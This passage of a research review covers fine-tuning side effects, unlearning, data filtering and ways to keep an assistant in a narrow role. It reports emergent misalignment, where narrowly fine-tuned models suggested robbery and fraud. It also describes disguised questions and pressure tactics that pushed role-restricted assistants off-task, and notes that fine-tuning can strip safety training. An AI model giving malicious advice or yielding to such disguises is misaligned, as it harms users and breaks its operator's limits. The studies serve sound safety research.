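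The researchers also compared supervised fine-tuning with *self-distillation*, in which the model writes its own answers while a second copy of the model, which can see the example answer, guides it token by token. They chose the settings for each method based on the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in nine kinds of ability the model already had.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss elsewhere |
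|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Using software tools | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| American bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods performed similarly on the first two tasks, but self-distillation was clearly better on the bar exam. Training on a model's own answers is therefore not necessary for keeping old abilities, though it sometimes helps. When Joshi and colleagues chose the chemistry settings based only on performance on the new task, supervised fine-tuning gained 2.2 more points on chemistry but lost 7.1 more elsewhere. Their main findings were the same with a model of 14 billion weights.

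A lower learning rate sometimes preserves more of a model's other abilities, but not always. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a model's score for following exact instructions fell from 73.9 to 54.4 at a high rate and only to 68.9 at a lower one, with similar gains in mathematics. The opposite happened in short training runs on Qwen3-14B-Base in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), where the same kind of score fell from 64.2 to 54.3 at the higher rate and to 40.5 at the lower. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025), which studied fine-tuning with very little data, a rate low enough to avoid severe forgetting also prevented the model from learning the task.

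Joshi and colleagues found most of the losses in tasks where the model had to write something, such as code, a mathematical solution or a reply that followed instructions. Scores on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and common sense stayed comparatively stable. This pattern fits suppression, since the model may still have the knowledge but express it badly. The researchers note that testing the same abilities in both formats would help to show whether suppression is the cause.

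### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the new task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large commercial model from OpenAI, to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that weren't about code, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to models trained on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset contained 6,000 examples. They tested the models on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank,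 starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Models fine-tuned on correct code or advice did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on a narrow subject is not enough to cause misalignment. Safety training did not prevent misalignment, which was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Its strength varied with the data. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only when three quarters was insecure. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Turner and colleagues, in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time.

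To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They searched 2.1 million features for those that had become more active, then intervened on the most promising ones. The feature with the strongest effect was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active in pretraining text that quotes morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to represent many kinds of character in pretraining, and that strengthening a malicious one is an easy way for fine-tuning to make bad advice more likely, which then affects answers on every subject.

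Later studies support this explanation but complicate it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, and that fine-tuning shifts internal activity in similar directions on the training questions and on unrelated ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a small set of directions that exist before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the model's activity eliminated the misalignment, but removing them from the weight updates during training did not, so blocking such updates may not prevent the effect.

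These interventions are good evidence of reuse in the strict sense, because one feature influences answers about money, health and politics. They are not evidence of greater problem-solving ability. GPT-4o could already describe a bank robbery, and fine-tuning changed when it would suggest one. The original behaviour had not disappeared from the weights, since 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce misalignment to 0.1%, and 120 examples of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

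### What a company can expect, and how to check

A company that fine-tunes a general model for tax returns should assume that the model keeps most of its other abilities. The model may answer a chemistry question badly because it treats the question as a tax query, but it may answer correctly if the user adds a few solved examples. Poor scores outside tax are therefore weak evidence that the model is limited to tax.

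The losses are more likely to affect how well the assistant does its own job. The ability to follow instructions is often among the first to suffer, and many requests depend on it. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found an average loss of 33.2 points in general abilities. It gives the example of a mathematics problem whose answer must be in lowercase letters. A model that solves the problem but ignores the instruction still fails. The assistant can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests. Jain and colleagues warn that if safety training is only a wrapper, a company may accidentally remove it while fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose.

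The company can't rely on its training records to detect these changes. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, neither the loss on the new task nor the movement of the weights distinguished severe forgetting from mild. The company has to test the model on the same questions before and after fine-tuning, compare the individual answers, and include tasks that require writing. It may not need many tests, because in the same experiments three of them (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine kinds of ability.

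A separate test should check how the model behaves on subjects unrelated to tax, especially if the training examples may contain errors. Even this test can miss early signs of misalignment. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, but they still found no misalignment in their behavioural test. A company that can see the model's internal activity could monitor such features, but one that fine-tunes through another firm's online service usually has to rely on behavioural tests.

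To find out whether an ability is gone, the company could briefly train a copy of the assistant on that ability and compare its progress with that of a similar model that never had it. If the copy learns much faster, the ability was probably only suppressed, and anyone who can fine-tune the model could revive it. Unlearning methods, which are meant to remove an ability, need to be tested the same way.

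## Can unwanted abilities be removed, or never learned?

Fine-tuning a general model for one job usually leaves most of its other abilities in the weights. A developer who wants a capable but narrow model can train it only on the narrow task, remove parts of a general model, train a general model to forget the unwanted abilities, or prevent the model from learning them. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) found an obstacle to each of the first two methods. Some narrow skills are very hard to learn without broader training, and networks often don't keep skills in separate parts.

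### Training on the narrow task alone

The *parity* of a set of binary digits is 1 if the set contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues built a family of tasks from this rule. Each input consists of control bits followed by task bits. Each control bit stands for one subtask, and each subtask has its own fixed positions among the task bits. The network must output the parity of all the task bits that belong to subtasks whose control bits are on. It has to learn the positions from examples.

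Take three control bits and nine task bits, with these positions:

- Subtask A uses positions 1, 4 and 8.
- Subtask B uses positions 2, 5 and 9.
- Subtask C uses positions 3, 6 and 7.

Suppose the control bits are 110, which turn on subtasks A and B, and the task bits are 101100101. The bits for A are 1, 1 and 0, with parity 0, and the bits for B are 0, 0 and 1, with parity 1. Together, these bits contain three ones, so the right answer is 1. Taking the parity of the two separate answers, 0 and 1, gives the same result, so a network that can already solve A and B only needs to combine two digits.

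The main experiment used 64 task bits and four subtasks, each depending on four of those bits. The composite task, with all four control bits on, depends on 16. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks with two layers of 128 units between input and output. When the training data contained the four subtasks and the composite task in equal shares, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of 40 networks learned it when the data contained only the composite task.

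Parity gives gradient descent very little signal because a nearly complete solution does no better than guessing. A network that tracks 15 of the 16 positions is right only half the time, since the missing bit reverses the answer in half of all cases. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The subtasks let the network find four sets of four positions separately and then combine the results.

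But this explanation is incomplete. Networks with a single layer of 128 units have no later layer to combine the four answers, yet 19 of 40 learned the composite task from the mixed data, though more slowly. Michaud and colleagues note that broad training must help these networks in some other way.

They also call the task fairly contrived and point out that in many real domains, developers can train capable models on data from that domain alone. A self-driving car does not need to learn from a broad collection of text, and AlphaZero's networks each mastered one board game without any other data. Even in the parity experiment, the broader data consisted only of the skill's own components. A developer who knew the components of a real skill could perhaps add only those to the training data, but nobody has a list of the components of drafting contracts or proving theorems.

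### Cutting a general model down

If broad training is necessary, a developer can start with a general model and keep only the parts that the narrow task needs. *Pruning* deletes components of a trained network, such as neurons. Michaud and colleagues gave each component *g* a score based on examples of the task they wanted to keep:

*s*(*g*) = | average loss with *g* − average loss without *g* |

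They deleted the components with the lowest scores first. Measuring every score this way takes too long in a language model, so there they estimated it from the slopes of the loss:

*ŝ*(*g*) = | Σ (∂*L*/∂θᵢ) · (−θᵢ) |

The sum runs over the weights θᵢ of the component. For a neuron with weights 0.5 and −0.2 and slopes 0.1 and 0.3, the sum is −0.05 + 0.06, so deleting the neuron should change the loss by about 0.01.

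Pruning would easily produce a narrow model if each skill had its own neurons. To test this, the researchers trained small networks on two composite parity tasks with separate subtasks, then pruned the networks to try to keep only one of the tasks. Accuracy on that task fell quickly during pruning, but 1,000 more training steps restored it. That is too few steps to learn the task from scratch, so the pruned network must have kept part of the mechanism.

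The researchers could also often recover some performance on the unwanted task, even after pruning as far as the wanted task allowed. How entangled the two skills were depended heavily on the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the training examples. Pruning therefore removed the unwanted skill for good in only some networks. One likely cause of such entanglement is superposition, in which the directions that represent different features overlap.

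A penalty during further training can separate skills more cleanly. Michaud and colleagues trained on the wanted task while minimising

*L* + λ Σ ‖θ(*g*)‖

where ‖θ(*g*)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights of neuron *g*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two neurons of size 3 and 4 add 7 to the sum. One neuron of size 5 has the same total of squared weights but adds only 5, so the penalty favours using few neurons and shrinking the others to zero. After 10,000 steps, the researchers could prune the parity network further without losing the wanted skill, and they could no longer recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning.

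They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about one billion weights, to predict Python code. For a given model size and amount of data, pruning followed by brief retraining worked better than training a small model from scratch. It also worked better than *distillation*, which trains a new model to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. The penalty was less useful here, because pruning and retraining without it reached the same performance more efficiently.

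Models that had lost random components started out worse than models pruned by score, but performed about as well after retraining. In one comparison, when the model pruned by score had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned model was at 1.301. The scores had evidently not identified a separate set of "Python neurons", perhaps partly because some of the estimates were poor. The estimated scores agreed fairly well with measured ones for neurons (a correlation of 0.80), but hardly at all for the dimensions that carry information between layers (0.05).

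Michaud and colleagues showed that pruning is an efficient way to make a small language model that is good at one task. They did not test what their pruned models could still do outside Python, so their results don't show whether such models are bad at other tasks. They say a more sophisticated way of choosing components might separate skills better.

### Training a model to forget

*Unlearning* leaves the model's size unchanged and uses further training to take out a particular ability. The developer collects a *forget set*, with examples of the unwanted ability, and a *retain set*, with examples of what the model should keep. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared three common methods:

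- *Gradient difference* reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so the loss rises there while it falls on the retain set.
- *Maximum entropy* trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens when it reads text from the forget set.
- *Representation misdirection* (RMU) changes the internal activity instead of the output. On the forget set, it pushes the activity in some layers towards a random direction. On the retain set, it keeps the activity close to what it was.

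Each method can make a model fail tests of the unwanted ability, but many studies have found that brief further training restores much of that ability. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning often added only a thin wrapper around an intact ability.

Better training targets would not necessarily solve the problem. Lee and colleagues trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. Judged by its behaviour, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean perfectly. But when the researchers then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, a difference that no test of the models' answers could have detected beforehand. They found the same pattern in models trained to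 lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a method meant to block relearning. It uses the fact that a unit that turns negative sums into zero gives gradient descent no slope to follow while its sum is well below zero. The developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on the forget set to see which units' sums rise, then pushes those sums far down in the real model. The method assumes that someone who later trains the model on different data would need the same units.

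### Distillation after unlearning

Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model. This new network took about as long to learn Korean as the English-only model did. The bilingual model still carried traces of Korean in its weights, whereas the new network had learned only from the English-only model's outputs.

This suggests applying an unlearning method and then distilling the resulting model into a new network. In experiments, the new network relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the model it imitated, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model that had never encountered the ability. The benefit depends on how well the unlearning worked. In the arithmetic experiment, the maximum entropy method left the model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction, which it was meant to keep, and 1.3% on multiplication and division,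 which it was meant to lose. RMU left 62% and 6.8%, and distillation then slowed relearning less.

Distilling into a completely new network costs a great deal of computing time. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the existing network and repairing it by distillation:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβ*N*

Here θ is the weights after unlearning, *N* is a set of random weights, β sets their scale, and α sets how much of the old network to replace. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if α and β are both 1, only random weights remain. Larger values of α made the unlearning last longer but the repair took more computation. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. A company that already plans to distil a large model into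 a cheaper one could add the unlearning step at little extra cost.

The evidence is weaker for a model that was not built for the experiment. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, to remove knowledge related to biological and computer security hazards. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. Other unlearning methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge. The researchers suspect that they distilled too briefly, using 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

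### Leaving the knowledge out of the training text

Developers can avoid the need for unlearning by removing the relevant text before pretraining. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted to keep the models from learning knowledge related to biological weapons, and they measured that knowledge with harmless questions about related topics in biology.

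Their filter first searched every document for terms from a list. More than 90% contained too few of these terms to need further checking, so they stayed in the data. The researchers either removed all the other documents or passed them to a small language model that judged their content. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

A model can answer many multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. On the original test, always choosing the longest of the four answers gave 46% accuracy. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On subjects other than biology, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

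The filtered models also withstood much more retraining than models with safeguards added afterwards. They substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. For comparison, the researchers tested other safeguards, including *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same training did not affect the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

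O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps many in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect collecting suitable text to be the greater obstacle, and mention that the question set and training text they used cost their creators over $200,000.

Filtering works less well when the missing information is in the prompt. The researchers had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to filtering impaired this ability, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and information supplied in the prompt. A filtered model with access to a search engine may therefore need further restrictions when it is used.

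Removing whole documents also discards harmless text and misses short passages in documents about other subjects. Models can learn from such passages, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases in its English training documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. A small classifier labeled each token based on its context, since "virus" can be a term in medicine or computer security. The researchers then either replaced medical tokens with a placeholder or left them readable but did not train the model to predict them.

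With whole-document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power. With token replacement, the figure was less than one seven-thousandth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

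To compare resistance to relearning, Rathi and Radford also applied RMU to an unfiltered model and then trained all the models on medical text. At 1.8 billion weights, the model with replaced tokens needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model to catch up with the unfiltered baseline. The model trained with whole documents filtered out needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

Filtering a subject out of training data may make it harder for a model to recognise questions it should refuse, depending on how the filtering is done. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with replaced tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suggest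 that the model with replaced tokens can tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It was worse, however, at telling neurology from infectious disease, so training it to discuss one and refuse the other would be hard.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can show without such knowledge. For example, models trained without toxic text have not become reliably harder to turn toxic. The researchers also found that training filtered models on documents with incorrect biology often raised scores on the hazard questions, possibly because the documents made the models better at guessing.

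### Confining an ability to chosen weights

Filtering requires accurate labels, because missed documents leave hazardous text in the training data and wrongly flagged ones take harmless text out. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that keeps the flagged text in the training data and controls which weights learn from it. This isolates an ability in a chosen part of the network, which the developer can delete after training.

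Shilov and colleagues improved it. They reserve some attention heads and neurons in each layer for the unwanted subject and treat three kinds of text differently:

- For text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- For text confidently labelled as harmless, they set the reserved weights to zero during the prediction, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
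- For all other text, every weight can change.

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. They tested this on a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. The reserved weights were those of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer.

Without its reserved weights, the routed model needed 350 steps of further training to regain the biology knowledge of an ordinary model. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment took equally long, while one unlearned with RMU took 50 steps. The routed model knew less biology than a model trained on everything except the biology articles, and it kept more knowledge of related subjects than the model trained without all four subjects. It learned everything else slightly more slowly, equivalent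 to wasting 5% to 6% of the computing power.

The main advantage over filtering appears when labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted ability, and left 144 million tokens of the Spanish text, a fifth of it, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text apparently changes mainly those weights too. Measurements of the slopes partly support this. Spanish changed the reserved weights much more than English did, but both languages changed the other weights by similar amounts.

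Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed the idea into a way of producing many versions of a model from one training run. They add several small modules next to the main MLP in each layer and add up the outputs:

*h*(out) = Σ *m*ᵢ · *E*ᵢ(*h*(in))

*E*₁ is the main MLP, and each other *E*ᵢ is a module for one subject. The switch *m*ᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off, and the main MLP is always on. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A company could give a hospital the version with virology and everyone else the version without it.

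The researchers score a model on each subject by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss, so a score of 1 matches the ordinary model. The score stays well above 0 even when the model has never read about the subject, because text on any subject consists largely of ordinary language. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the modular method scored close to data filtering. It needed one training run to produce five versions of a model, while filtering needed five. With only half the data labelled, the score on the unwanted subjects was 0.60 for the modular method and 0.85 for filtering.

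Its resistance to relearning is less certain. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on about 0.5 million tokens per subject, far fewer than the 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' test. They also found that separate LoRA updates for each subject worked about as well when all the data had labels, but combining several updates usually lowered performance. It is still unknown whether later stages of training, such as fine-tuning on instructions, would preserve the separation.

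Gradient routing can also be used during reinforcement learning. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a model with two small sets of added weights. When a detector flags unintended behaviour, training updates only the set meant for deletion, at double strength to compensate for not updating the other set. The developer can then switch off the set meant for deletion. This addresses behaviour that appears during training and that filtering the pretraining text could not have removed.

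### Cost, robustness and the kind of ability

A developer using filtering or gradient routing has to decide what to exclude before training, while unlearning and pruning work on a finished model.

| Method | Main cost | Resistance to relearning | Where the evidence is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training from scratch | May fail when a skill builds on others | The model never learned other domains | Domains with their own data, such as board games |
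| Pruning | Brief retraining | Varied by seed in small networks, untested in the Python models | Small models for one job |
| Unlearning | Low | Weak | Suppressing specific knowledge |
| Unlearning, then distillation | Up to 60–80% of retraining for the full effect | Close to filtering in small models | A language, or some arithmetic operations |
| Data filtering | Little for the filter, but a new pretraining run for each version | Strongest evidence, up to 305 million tokens | Specific factual knowledge |
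| Gradient routing | A new pretraining run, with up to 6% lost efficiency in one test | Close to filtering in smaller tests | Specific subjects, especially with incomplete labels |

Almost all of these experiments removed knowledge of a subject or a language. Multiplication and division are closer to reasoning skills, but examples of them are easy to recognise and separate from other text. Planning is harder to separate because recipes, court judgments and computer programs all contain examples of it. A filter that removed every example would also remove much of the text that makes a model useful. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap this much.

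The same difficulty affects specialised skills that depend on general ones. Leaving out cybersecurity papers keeps a model from learning the facts in them, but a model that is very good at programming might still work out how to find flaws in software, as Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview suggests. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted cybersecurity papers, which doesn't show whether the models could find such flaws. Better reasoning could also make filtering less effective, because a model could make better use of the filtered-out facts if someone supplies them in the prompt.

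## Can a general model be held to a narrow role when it is used?

A company that can't remove a model's unwanted abilities can still restrict how people use the model. Suppose a bank wants an assistant that explains how to check a balance or activate a card. It usually rents access to a general model and builds a system around it from three kinds of parts:

- *Instructions*, or the system prompt, are text that the model reads before every conversation. They describe the role and tell the model to decline everything else.
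- *Filters* are separate programs that check the customer's message before the model reads it, or the model's reply before the customer sees it.
- *Tools* are functions that the model can call, such as a search of the bank's help pages. The bank decides which ones to connect.

Instructions, filters and tool limits don't change the model's weights. Instructions make some replies more likely than others, and filters block some messages. Limiting the assistant's tools restricts only what it can do outside the conversation. Without a payment tool, it can't transfer money, whatever a customer persuades it to write, but it needs no tool to write a poem or solve a physics problem. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) mentions shopping assistants that give customers programming advice.

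### Testing 21 narrow roles

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well instructions alone keep a model in its role. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including one for travel bookings and one for a bank, called BankHelper. They told BankHelper that it could explain balances, card activation and general banking questions, but could not carry out transactions, give financial advice or discuss unrelated subjects. They also warned it against requests to ignore the rules and gave it a fixed sentence for refusals.

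The researchers tested each assistant with three sets of questions:

- For the in-scope questions, ChatGPT wrote 50 per role. Three people checked them, and the researchers replaced any that fell outside the role.
- The plain out-of-scope questions were 3,351 short multiple-choice questions from MMLU, on subjects from astronomy to international law.
- For the disguised questions, a language model rewrote each of these to look like a task for the role. For a bank, it might present the possible answers as transaction codes and add that a refusal would disrupt a compliance audit.

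A second language model judged that 98.6% of the disguised questions kept their original content. The plain questions are less certain to be out of scope for every role, because the filtering step compared each question with only one randomly chosen role.

The overall score combines *A*, the share of in-scope questions that the model accepts, with *R*, the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised questions:

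score = 2*AR* / (*A* + *R*)

A model that answers everything or refuses everything scores zero. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 99.6% of in-scope questions, but refused only 69.7% of the plain questions and 4.2% of the disguised ones. Its *R* is therefore 37.0% and its score 53.9. The table shows English results for some of the 26 models.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain out-of-scope refused | Disguised refused | Score |
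|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

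Several models that almost always refused a plain question usually answered it once it was disguised as part of their job. Mistral resisted better than the other openly available models in the table, but it turned away more than a quarter of legitimate customers. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. A high score shows only that a model resists these particular disguises. Lei and colleagues used another rewriting method, which they did not publish, to get both Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 to answer a programming question outside their role.

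The disguise also made the answers less reliable. Llama's accuracy was 71.3% on questions rewritten for BankHelper, compared with 83.5% on the originals. In a role for personnel questions, Llama at first refused 69% of disguised questions, but after it had answered one, it refused only 3% of those that followed.

More detailed instructions made Mistral refuse more disguised questions, but also accept fewer in-scope ones. With only the first paragraph of its instructions, it refused 7% of disguised questions and accepted 91% of in-scope questions. With all eight paragraphs, it refused 77% and accepted 72%. Llama refused at most 5% of disguised questions however many paragraphs it received.

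Written reasoning doesn't reliably keep a model in its role either. The researchers tested seven sizes of Qwen3 with and without it. Reasoning lowered the score at five sizes and raised it at two. At those two sizes, the reasoning version was a separately released model, while at the other five the same model ran in both modes, so training may matter more than the reasoning itself.

### Reminding the model of its role

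Lei and colleagues tried two remedies that add text after the customer's question. One tells the model to forget the text above and focus on its original instructions. The other asks it to reduce the question to its simplest form, which should remove the disguise. The table shows the overall scores.

| Model | No remedy | Simplify the question | Return to the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.9 | 77.3 | 95.0 |
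| Qwen3-30B | 65.1 | 83.2 | 91.9 |
| Phi-4 | 70.3 | 88.6 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 83.6 | 71.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.8 | 57.5 | 51.2 |

The reminder to return to the instructions helped Llama most, raising its refusal of disguised questions from 4% to 85% with almost no loss of in-scope answers. Gemma became too strict and accepted only 37% of in-scope questions. Mistral improved in English but accepted only 30% of in-scope questions in Chinese and 19% in Hindi. A bank would therefore have to test the reminder on its own model and in each language its customers use.

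Both remedies also require the model to begin its reply with "Yes" or "No" to show whether it will answer. Some of the gain may come from this forced decision, and a test with only the yes-or-no requirement would show how much.

### Training a model to refuse other tasks

Developers can also fine-tune a model to stay within its role. Yunis and colleagues compared several ways to do this in models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning trained a model to answer wanted requests normally and reply "I cannot answer that" to all others. Preference training used both replies to each request and made the better one more likely. Circuit breaking kept the model's internal activity roughly unchanged on wanted requests and pushed it in a different direction on unwanted ones. The researchers also trained a probe that uses the model's internal activity to accept or reject each request.

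In one experiment, the wanted tasks were six kinds of text work, such as summarising and judging the tone of a review. The unwanted examples were mathematics problems and programs whose output the model had to work out. The last column shows unwanted requests of kinds absent from training.

| Method | Wanted requests refused | Unwanted refused, familiar kinds | Unwanted refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
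| Instructions only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then circuit breaking | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breaking | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Nearly every method handled the kinds of request used in training. New kinds were harder, and supervised fine-tuning did worse on them than instructions alone. Fine-tuning improved greatly when the researchers trained on more kinds of unwanted request. They recommend supervised fine-tuning, along with probes, wherever varied examples are available, partly because circuit breaking is difficult to tune. Circuit breaking also often produces repeated nonsense words instead of a polite refusal. The researchers count this as a successful rejection, but customers of a business such as a bank might not find it acceptable.

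None of the methods was close to perfect against users who tried to get around them, for example by adding a second set of instructions or starting with an in-scope exchange. Circuit breaking and the probe were the most robust overall, although the probe also refused many wanted requests. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training changed the model's activity mainly near the end of the prompt, whereas circuit breaking changed it throughout. The researchers think this explains why circuit breaking was more robust than the other two training methods. The pattern also fits the evidence that fine-tuning often adds a thin wrapper around intact abilities.

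Lei and colleagues got a much worse result with fine-tuning. They used 2,000 questions from ten roles to teach models to tell in-scope from out-of-scope questions, and the score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights fell from 50.9 to 8.9. Their goal was harder, since the model had to follow whatever role its instructions described, while Yunis and colleagues trained each model for a fixed set of tasks. The method may also have contributed, because the example answers to in-scope questions came from the model running without role instructions, and training on them may have taught it to ignore such instructions.

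### Limiting the computation itself

Instructions and filters leave the model's full ability available for every request. If an unwanted answer gets through once in 1,000 attempts, a user who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing one. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) propose borrowing the principle of *least privilege* from computer security, which gives each user or program only the access it needs. For a language model, they define access as the internal computations that a request can use.

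Their method splits a weight table *W* into a sum of simple parts, ordered so that the system can use only the first *g* of them:

*W*(*g*) = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*_g *a*_g

Each *a* is a row of numbers that measures one property of the input, and each *b* is a column that gives the direction of the resulting output. The number *g* limits the rank of the whole table, whereas LoRA limits only the rank of its correction.

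Suppose a table turns the input (1, 0) into (3, 1) and the input (0, 1) into (1, 3). Its first part turns both inputs into (2, 2), and its second part turns them into (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With *g* = 2, the system adds both parts and gets the right outputs. With *g* = 1, it uses only the first part, so both inputs give (2, 2), and later layers that receive only this output have no information about which input produced it. Restoring the second part reverses the change, because the system never deleted it.

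Simply cutting off parts of a trained model ruins its performance, so the researchers fine-tuned the model at both full rank and a randomly chosen lower rank in every training step. This taught it to work at many ranks. When the model is in use, a monitor examines each request, a decision rule chooses the rank *g*, and the system runs the model at that rank.

In one test, a model with a billion weights was used to detect whether one string of letters contains another. It was almost always right at its full rank of 2,048, and right 76% of the time at rank 128. A rule that started at a low rank and raised it whenever the model's confidence was low reached 89% with an average rank of 291. This saves computation on easy questions, but it would not keep a bank's assistant in its role. The assistant could answer an easy chemistry question at the lowest rank, and on a hard one its confidence would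 be low, so the rule would raise the rank.

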